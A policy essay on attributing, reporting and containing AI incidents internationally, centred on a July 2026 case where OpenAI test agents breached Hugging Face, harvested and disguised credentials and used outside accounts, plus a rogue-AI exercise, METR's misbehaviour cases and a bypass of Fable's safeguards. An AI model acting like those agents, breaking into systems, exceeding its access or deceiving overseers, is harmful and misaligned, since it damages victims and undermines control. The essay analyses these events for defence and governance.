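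Hugging Face could also have detected the attack sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an AI system that sorts security alerts and looks for connections. But several of Hugging Face's tools had produced signals during the attack, and nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. About 44% of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

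By 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail, but it couldn't name the attacker and didn't know whether the agents used a hosted model or an open-weight one. The agents had worked through ordinary public websites and an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal's platform was not breached. An investigator who looked only at where the traffic came from might have blamed Modal or its customer.

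The companies identified the source almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the stolen credentials cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. Hugging Face then reported that in its own investigation it had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face therefore already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, but when it found or understood that evidence is not public.

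On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the company connected it with Hugging Face only after the two had compared their findings. That was a week after the attack ended and eleven days after it began.

The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read data in the other two. OpenAI disclosed this on 28 July, more than two weeks after the agents' attack, and was still notifying the services. An owner who had not noticed anything would have had to wait for OpenAI's warning.

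This was a fairly easy case for attribution. Both companies are based in the United States, and OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer. Hugging Face published its account of the attack, and OpenAI's staff could read it and ask questions the next day. Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's application and used them to reconstruct the attack. Getting those logs would probably have been much harder if the server had been in a country whose companies refused to deal with Hugging Face.

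### A Chinese model for the investigation

The attack involved too many actions for people to review, so Hugging Face needed AI to analyse it. It first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so none of the stolen passwords in the logs had to leave its systems. The model helped the investigators do in hours what would usually take days. The agents had disguised much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. GLM-5.2 helped decode the rest.

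An American company used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models. A US law against Chinese models, or a Chinese ban on releasing them abroad, could have removed this option. Beijing has discussed export limits with companies including Z.ai.

Providers could partly solve the problem by giving trusted investigators access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the incident. But an American provider might be reluctant to give the same access to a Chinese or Russian response team, which would then need an open-weight model or a domestic one.

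Open-weight models hinder detection because providers cannot see the attacker's prompts, but these models also help because a victim can investigate without a foreign company's permission.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The July incident was settled in a few days, before any government had blamed another. An exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, explored what officials might do in a much deadlier case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played senior officials advising the US president.

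In the first of two turns of a game, a cyberattack has disrupted vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players have to recommend a response without knowing who is responsible.

Their recommendations depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
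- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

The United States could not easily ask China for close cooperation while mobilising against it around Taiwan, so misjudging the source of the attack would have been harmful. If players treated a rogue AI as a Chinese attack, they would antagonise a government whose help they needed. If they mistook a Chinese attack for a rogue AI, they might share sensitive information about American defences with the attacker.

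In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up beforehand, and a way to establish whether an AI attack was deliberate or accidental.

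Players also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps would give investigators more time. But players moved towards more aggressive responses because they were uncertain about further attacks, so the pressure to choose a culprit could grow during the investigation.

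The exercise is evidence of how analysts and officials reason, but it does not forecast what a government would do. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 were current or former officials. All played the American side, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would respond to an accusation. The designers also chose to reveal the cause after a week, whereas a real investigation might take longer or end in disagreement.

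### How broken contact leads to blaming the wrong party

Schneier, a security expert, asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company, and writes, "This would be an international crisis." The technical facts would have been the same, but American investigators would have had more reason to suspect a government and fewer ways to rule one out.

To the victims, the 2025 campaign and the 2026 accident would have looked similar. In both, AI agents worked at high speed, collected passwords, moved through internal networks and copied private data. Most of the evidence that the first was espionage and the second a failed test was in the records of the companies running the models.

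A victim has some clues about intent. The agents at Hugging Face looked for answers to a particular test, and they ran destructive commands on its cloud systems only in a mode that simulates the result. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a careful spy would also avoid causing damage, and might take only a few files.

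*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven warning signs that a system is escaping control, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised attempts to gain resources. These signs could help a developer recognise a rogue AI, but they would be less useful to a foreign government trying to rule out a deliberate attack, because an AI agent working for spies would also deceive people and gain resources without permission.

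Investigators therefore need the developer's records, and a country that has broken off contact is unlikely to provide them. Its silence is easy to misread. Suppose American officials trace an attack to China and think it equally likely that the Chinese government ordered it or that a Chinese company lost control of a test. They ask Beijing for the company's records. To put some invented numbers on this, suppose a guilty government would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 82%:

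0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

But an innocent government might refuse as often as a guilty one if the two countries had stopped talking, because it might suspect a trick or have no official with the authority to reply. If both would refuse 90% of the time, a refusal leaves the probability of guilt at 50%. Officials who still interpret silence as they did when relations were better would wrongly put it at 82%.

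An innocent government could also deny an attack in good faith and be wrong. If someone had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company would probably have said no, because it did not find the connection until five days later. A rival state could easily mistake a denial followed by an admission for a failed cover-up.

Accidents also give guilty governments a better excuse. After July 2026, a state caught using AI agents for espionage can plausibly claim that a laboratory test went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so such a claim would not sound unusual. Another government could check it only by seeing the prompts or other records from the test, which the accused state might withhold for legitimate reasons of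 secrecy.

### Whether separate observers catch more

Fragmentation can also help with detection. If every country relied on one provider or one security company, they would all miss whatever it missed. Separate national observers use different tools and have different interests, so one might notice what another overlooked or preferred not to report.

The July incident partly supports this. OpenAI missed or underestimated several warnings about its models, while an independent company caught the models breaking into its systems. The incident also suggests that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own failures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, such as escaping from a test, inventing results or going against what users wanted. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the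 worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour in the July incident, with OpenAI's cooperation.

Observers inside a national network can also see activity that outsiders cannot. Kempen and colleagues rented machines in mainland China that recorded a campaign their machines elsewhere in Asia barely registered. A Chinese response team might notice such a campaign long before anyone abroad.

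If Russian and Chinese users switch to domestic AI services, the companies running those services will see prompts that American providers never would. Those companies may not look for attacks on foreign targets, especially if the attacker works for their own government.

Separate observers are more useful for detection than for attribution. If three organisations in different countries each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an attack, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. But if investigators need records from all three to identify the attacker, and each organisation has an independent 50% chance of handing them over, the chance of getting the full set is 12.5%. Fragmentation could leave many countries aware that something is wrong but unable to agree on who caused it.

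The calculation also assumes that whoever notices the attack warns the others. If a Chinese team discovers an American company's runaway agents and keeps quiet, the discovery does not help the victims. Countries also do not need to divide the internet to have their own observers, because a country with open connections can still run its own sensors, train its own investigators and keep an open-weight model ready for them.

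Sharing information does not require giving foreigners access to a whole network. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing a few stolen credentials, a server name and an account on an outside service. Rival governments could exchange a similarly short list if each knew whom to send it to and believed the other would answer.

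## Cooperation between countries on cyber and AI incidents

Cyber incident responders have kept lists of foreign contacts since about 1990. A computer emergency response team (CERT) handles cyber incidents for a country, company or sector. Carnegie Mellon University opened the first one in 1988, after the Morris worm crippled thousands of machines on the early internet. When another worm spread the next year, teams struggled to reach one another, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It has since grown to several hundred teams around the world.

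### How response teams work together

Suppose a Japanese team finds that a hacked server in Poland is attacking Japanese banks. The response would typically go like this:

1. The Japanese team looks up its Polish counterpart in FIRST's directory, or asks a team it already knows for an introduction.
2. It sends indicators, which are traces that other people can search for, such as the server's address, the name of a site that the malicious software contacts, or the fingerprint of a file. A colour label indicates how far the Poles may pass them on. Red means to nobody else, and clear means to anyone.
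3. It asks the Polish team to get the server taken offline. National teams often have no power to order this, so the Poles forward the request to the hosting company, which can suspend the customer for breaking its terms of service.
4. Both teams post the indicators to a shared database, and teams elsewhere check their own networks for them.

No treaty requires incident response teams to help each other across borders. Existing teams vouch for each new one, and cooperation then depends mostly on reputation. Teams can get help quickly because they don't have to wait for a court, whereas a police request for a hosting customer's identity can take months under a legal-assistance treaty. But a hosting company can ignore a voluntary request, and a team can stop answering if its government objects.

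Threat indicators will be less useful against AI agents that keep changing their servers and methods. Comparing stolen passwords and account names, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026, may stay useful for longer.

### Conficker

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, led to one of the broadest responses of this kind. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, and within a few months it infected millions of computers, which then waited for instructions.

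Each day the worm used the date to calculate a new list of domain names, and every infected machine tried to contact them. The worm's operators needed to register only one of these names to deliver their instructions, so defenders could not stop the instructions by seizing one server.

Researchers worked out the formula Conficker used to generate domain names, so they could calculate the lists in advance. The early versions produced 250 names a day in no more than eight top-level domains, including .com and China's .cn. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, to register or block the names before Conficker's creators could use them. It included security companies, ICANN and several of the registries that run top-level domains, including China's CNNIC.

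Conficker's authors responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains, most of which belonged to countries. ICANN and the volunteers had about four weeks to persuade roughly a hundred registries to help, and many of these had never worked with them.

They needed nearly all of the registries, as some rough arithmetic shows. Each machine with the new version tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day. If the names were spread evenly, one country's domain would contain about 455 of them, and each machine would try 4.55 of those on average. Had that country refused to help, and had the authors registered all 455 names, the share of machines reaching them in a single day would have been:

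1 − e^(−4.55) ≈ 99%

A refusal by one registry could have undone most of the work of the other 109. Even one unblocked domain name would have reached about 1% of the machines each day.

The registries cooperated, and the malware's creators largely lost the use of domain names. However, the new version could also pass files directly between infected machines. In April, the creators used this feature to send some machines an update that installed spam software and a fake antivirus program.

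Blocking the domain names contained Conficker but did not clean the infected machines. In 2015, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after the worm's authors had lost control of it. Countries with national clean-up centres did no better than others.

Conditions were also unusually favorable for cooperation, because the domain names were predictable, blocking them required little work from each registry, and no government appeared to gain from the worm. A rogue AI that carried its own model would not need to wait for instructions, so blocking a list of domain names might not slow it at all.

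### How politics has cut the links

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. The association had also suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export restrictions.

A suspended response team can still email a foreign colleague, who may well reply. But it loses access to the members' lists and meetings, which give strangers much of their reason to trust it. There is also a case for the suspensions, because some response teams work for governments that run attacks themselves, and sending those teams indicators could warn the attackers that they have been detected. Nobody seems to have measured how much the suspensions have slowed incident handling.

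A Chinese rule that took effect in September 2021 bars people from giving details of an unpublished flaw in software or network equipment to foreigners other than the product's maker. It also requires companies that make these products to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it.

The best-known test of the rule came that November. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one short line of text. Chen reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The ministry said it heard about the flaw from someone else, and only on 9 December. It suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

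Chen had done what security researchers everywhere expect, and the rule allowed it, but Alibaba got into trouble for not telling the ministry. After this case, Chinese companies will presumably tell the ministry at least as early as they tell a foreign maintainer, so the state may learn of a serious flaw before there is a patch. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule might help explain why Chinese state-backed hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, though it could not prove this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a milder rule, which gives manufacturers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are already using.

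China's ban on telling foreigners about unpublished flaws could matter more in an AI incident. If a rogue AI in China were spreading through such a flaw, a Chinese responder could lawfully warn the product's maker, but not a response team in Germany. The German team would have to wait for the maker or the Chinese government to tell them.

Some national laws restrict where evidence is stored or who can receive it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Russia requires telecoms operators to store communications records in Russia for up to three years. In 2022 India ordered companies to keep six months of logs in the country, although officials later accepted storage abroad if a company could produce the logs on request. These laws may give domestic investigators better records, but foreign investigators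 need the government's permission to see them.

### What still works

Some cooperation has continued despite bad relations between governments. The Asia-Pacific association of incident response teams, APCERT, includes teams from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and they practise together every year. It has probably lasted because its members tend to stick to technical matters.

United Nations member states also launched a directory of contacts in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical expert whom others may contact about a serious cyber incident, and more than a hundred states have joined. The UN sends test messages to check that the contacts answer, but they do not have to act on a request or even give a useful reply. The directory does not depend on one country's sanctions, and it needs no new agreement to cover AI, because an AI agent that breaks into foreign servers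 has caused a cyber incident. A government could already use the directory to send a first warning about such an incident.

### Who has to report an AI incident

A government cannot warn other countries about an accident it has not heard of, so these warnings depend heavily on what developers must report at home. The EU, California and China have all written reporting rules, but what triggers a report differs greatly among them.

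The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta declined. A separate article covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or hiring, though the EU has moved to postpone most of the rules for those systems to the end of 2027 or later.

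California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. China has no equivalent law for advanced models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content, and its general rules on cyber incidents took effect in November 2025.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who is told abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable models | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or rights; serious security breaches, including a model's theft or escape | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nobody outside the EU |
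| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm of the same kinds | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Authority of the country where it happened | Nobody outside the EU |
| California | Injury or death from stolen model parameters or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if the danger is imminent | Nobody |
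| China, cyber incidents | Damage above set thresholds, such as a leak of a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Regulators and, for critical infrastructure, police | Nobody |
| China, generative AI | Illegal content | None fixed | Regulators | Nobody |

None of these duties requires anyone to warn a foreign government outside the bloc. California's agency may pass reports to the federal government, which could then tell other governments, but the law does not require it to.

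The reporting triggers also leave gaps. On a plain reading, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a security breach under the EU's code. In California, loss of control has to injure or kill someone to count, so the attack might not have qualified unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deceiving their developer. China's thresholds mostly concern damage to China, so a Chinese company whose agents attacked only foreigners might have nothing to report.

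If an AI system's copies doubled daily, one copy would become about 33,000 in the 15 days that California allows for reporting an incident. China's deadlines are much better suited to a spreading program, but a company can meet a four-hour deadline only after it has noticed the incident. Short deadlines also have drawbacks, because first reports are often wrong and a regulator may receive a large number of them.

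### Shared formats and the network of institutes

If countries started exchanging reports, they would need to describe incidents in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. It covers details such as what happened, when, and what harm resulted. These help people compare incidents over the years and spot patterns, but someone trying to stop an ongoing attack needs other details, such as addresses, stolen account names and a phone number. China is not an OECD member, but it could still use the format.

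Government AI institutes have their own network, which began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. In late 2025 it changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Members have tested models together and compared methods. They could probably reach one another quickly in a crisis, and they employ people who understand the models. But the network does not run an emergency service, and China was not a founding member.

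China's government dislikes groupings of this kind. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The United States and China have the most advanced AI, but existing institutions do not connect their AI experts.

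### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because Washington saw the talks as a way to manage specific risks, while Beijing saw them more as part of stabilising the whole relationship.

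The Geneva channel between the United States and China produced "modest" results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

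The United States and China were slow to resume talks on AI. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to set up a government dialogue on AI. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting would at best settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

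On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The system would cover incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue and said they had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

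Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. AI is the seventh item on the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

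The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same as the Chinese one, except that it uses "Super Intelligence" throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The discrepancy is small, but the negotiators have yet to agree on much harder terms, such as "serious incident".

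The official texts contain only an agreement to talk and to set up a channel, not the signed AI pact that some websites have reported.

On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the report of it relies on an American official's account of a conversation.

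It is unclear whether officials held the separate November exchange. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As far as is publicly known, this had not changed by early December.

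### What the channel would carry

The most detailed proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. After the May summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh proposed one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The channel would cover sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and which endanger life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. It would not cover a slow decline in a model's performance.

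Governments could use the proposed channel for incidents such as a malfunctioning autonomous system, a model that criminals have stolen and spread, or a compromised system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The messages would be factual and technical. Governments would not use the channel to accuse each other, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy, and they would handle clearly hostile state attacks elsewhere. Taking part would be voluntary.

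Existing hotlines would work poorly for AI incidents. Officials must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call on the Defense Telephone Link between the US and Chinese militaries. The people who answer diplomatic and military lines also may not know enough about AI to assess what they are told.

Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to use the channel for routine messages too, so that it works when they need it. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". This seems right, if only because a contact list goes out of date quickly when nobody uses it.

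Another IAPS paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue in which officials would notify each other of incidents, review them afterwards, agree on definitions and share information regularly. The proposal is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese navies and air forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways.

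Chinese commentators seem to want firmer commitments. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post on the November agenda, that the channel must not remain a verbal promise. It said the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them fails to report. The IAPS researchers leave out penalties because they think a voluntary channel is easier to agree on. They are probably right about that, but a government could then stay silent about an embarrassing accident without breaking any promise. Penalties would require proof that a government had known about an incident and kept quiet.

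### Trust, secrecy and the people on the other end

The strongest reason to doubt a US–China AI channel is the record of the existing hotlines. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the Beijing–Washington line went unanswered after the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. China left the military line dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Partly because Beijing has tended to stop answering when tension was highest, Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, though they admit that no channel is immune to political shocks.

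An AI accident might be different, because it could also endanger China, which would then want information about it. Both governments now appear to take such accidents seriously. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But a government that received a warning would have to believe it before acting, and during a crisis over Taiwan it might suspect a trick.

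Some people in China doubt American motives. A commentator named Chen told Asia Times that the United States would not compromise on technology and export controls, and that its interest in talks was a tactic before the November midterm elections. The prediction about technology and export controls has held up so far, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips were straining relations by 20 November. The claim about the midterms looks weaker, since Trump and Bessent were still discussing AI with Beijing after the vote.

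Secrecy is a separate problem. To warn China that a model has escaped, American officials would have to reveal something about what the model can do and which safeguards failed, and a rival could use both facts. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, recommend the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This is a reasonable argument for American participation, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say as little as possible.

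The most useful facts in a first warning may not be very secret. Officials could send the network addresses a rogue system is using, the flaw it exploits, whether it copies itself and what has slowed it down, without describing how the developer built the model. Even so, China's rule on unpublished flaws could force a Chinese company to go through a government ministry first, and an American company might fear lawsuits if it admitted fault before it understood what had happened.

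It is also unclear who would answer. For the United States, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests leading models. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. But the talks have so far run through Bessent's Treasury and the trade consultations. The officials involved have the authority to make a deal, but they are not the people one would want to call in an emergency about a self-copying program. If the channel stays with them, a quarrel over tariffs could also close it. Elmgren and Koh were already worried that China might demand concessions in return for taking part.

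A channel between two countries also leaves out everyone else. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter article on the May summit, argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Elmgren and Koh prefer to begin with two countries and leave room for others to join later, because more members would bring more delay and competing agendas. Until then, if copies of an American model were running in Brazil and Kazakhstan, Washington could alert Beijing through the new channel but would need another way to alert Brazil and Kazakhstan.

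## Shutting down an AI system across borders

Officials who know which AI system is causing harm can try to stop it through the company that runs it, the networks it uses, or the machines that hold its copies. A company can often act within hours. Cutting networks takes many more people, and removing every copy may require help from every country that has one.

### What a provider can switch off

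A company that hosts a model can close a user's account, stop a particular process, or withdraw the model from everyone. Closing an account stops misuse only until the attacker opens another one, as resellers did whenever Anthropic banned the accounts they used to supply Chinese laboratories. Stopping a process works against a rogue agent still running on the company's servers, but the company cannot control a copy that the model has made of itself on a machine elsewhere.

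Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide in June 2026. It had released both on 9 June. They use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, inside or outside the United States.

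Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that they were unavailable within hours. Older Claude models kept working.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, but if it is true, withdrawing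 Fable took very little away from attackers.

On 26 June the US government let some American organisations have Mythos back. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

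The withdrawal shows that one government can stop a hosted model worldwide in an evening. But this case was easy because Anthropic and the cloud companies that also offered Fable (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) are all American, Anthropic obeyed at once, and the model did not act to stay online.

The order was also crude. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign employees from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. The order's legal basis is also unsettled. The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement immediately by letter, but it is very unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Until the law is clearer, a company could challenge an order in court, and even a few days' delay would matter if a system was copying itself.

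### Models that nobody can recall

A shutdown order cannot retrieve an open-weight model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says people around the world share published weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. The article still calls for restrictions on dangerous models, and compares Peng's objection to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding.

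A ban could remove a model from public libraries and from the services that run it for customers, which would stop many casual users. Large models also need expensive chips, so cloud companies could refuse to host a banned one, if they could recognise it on machines whose contents they don't normally inspect. But a ban would not affect a worm that carries the model or fetches it from a private copy.

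*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 both the US and Chinese governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Such limits could at least prevent growth in the supply of models that cannot be recalled.

### Why a switch loses its reach

Many foreign politicians took the June withdrawal as proof that their countries depended too much on the United States. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes European officials calling for their own models and computing power. The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc.

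Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and the withdrawal strengthened the case for it. The plan relies on an estimated €422 billion of investment, and the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard.

A sovereign cloud does not by itself protect a country from an American shutdown order. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that hosting data and computing in France would not prevent the United States from switching off American services there. To be independent, a country also needs a model that no foreign company can withdraw, and open-weight models are the easiest to get. A Lawfare analysis reports that countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight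 models as "something you can control".

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe how quickly competitors took advantage of the withdrawal. The next day, the Chinese start-up Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which it advertised as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. But large models take much longer than a few days to train, so the order can have affected only when these models were released and how they were advertised.

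They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Low prices probably explain much of this growth, since it began long before the order.

Suppose ten countries use the same American provider. Washington can stop the provider's model in all ten with one order. If six of them move to open-weight models on their own clouds, the order reaches only four, and seven governments would have to act to stop a dangerous system in all ten. Each time Washington orders a shutdown for a disputed reason, it gives other countries another reason to move to systems it can't shut down.

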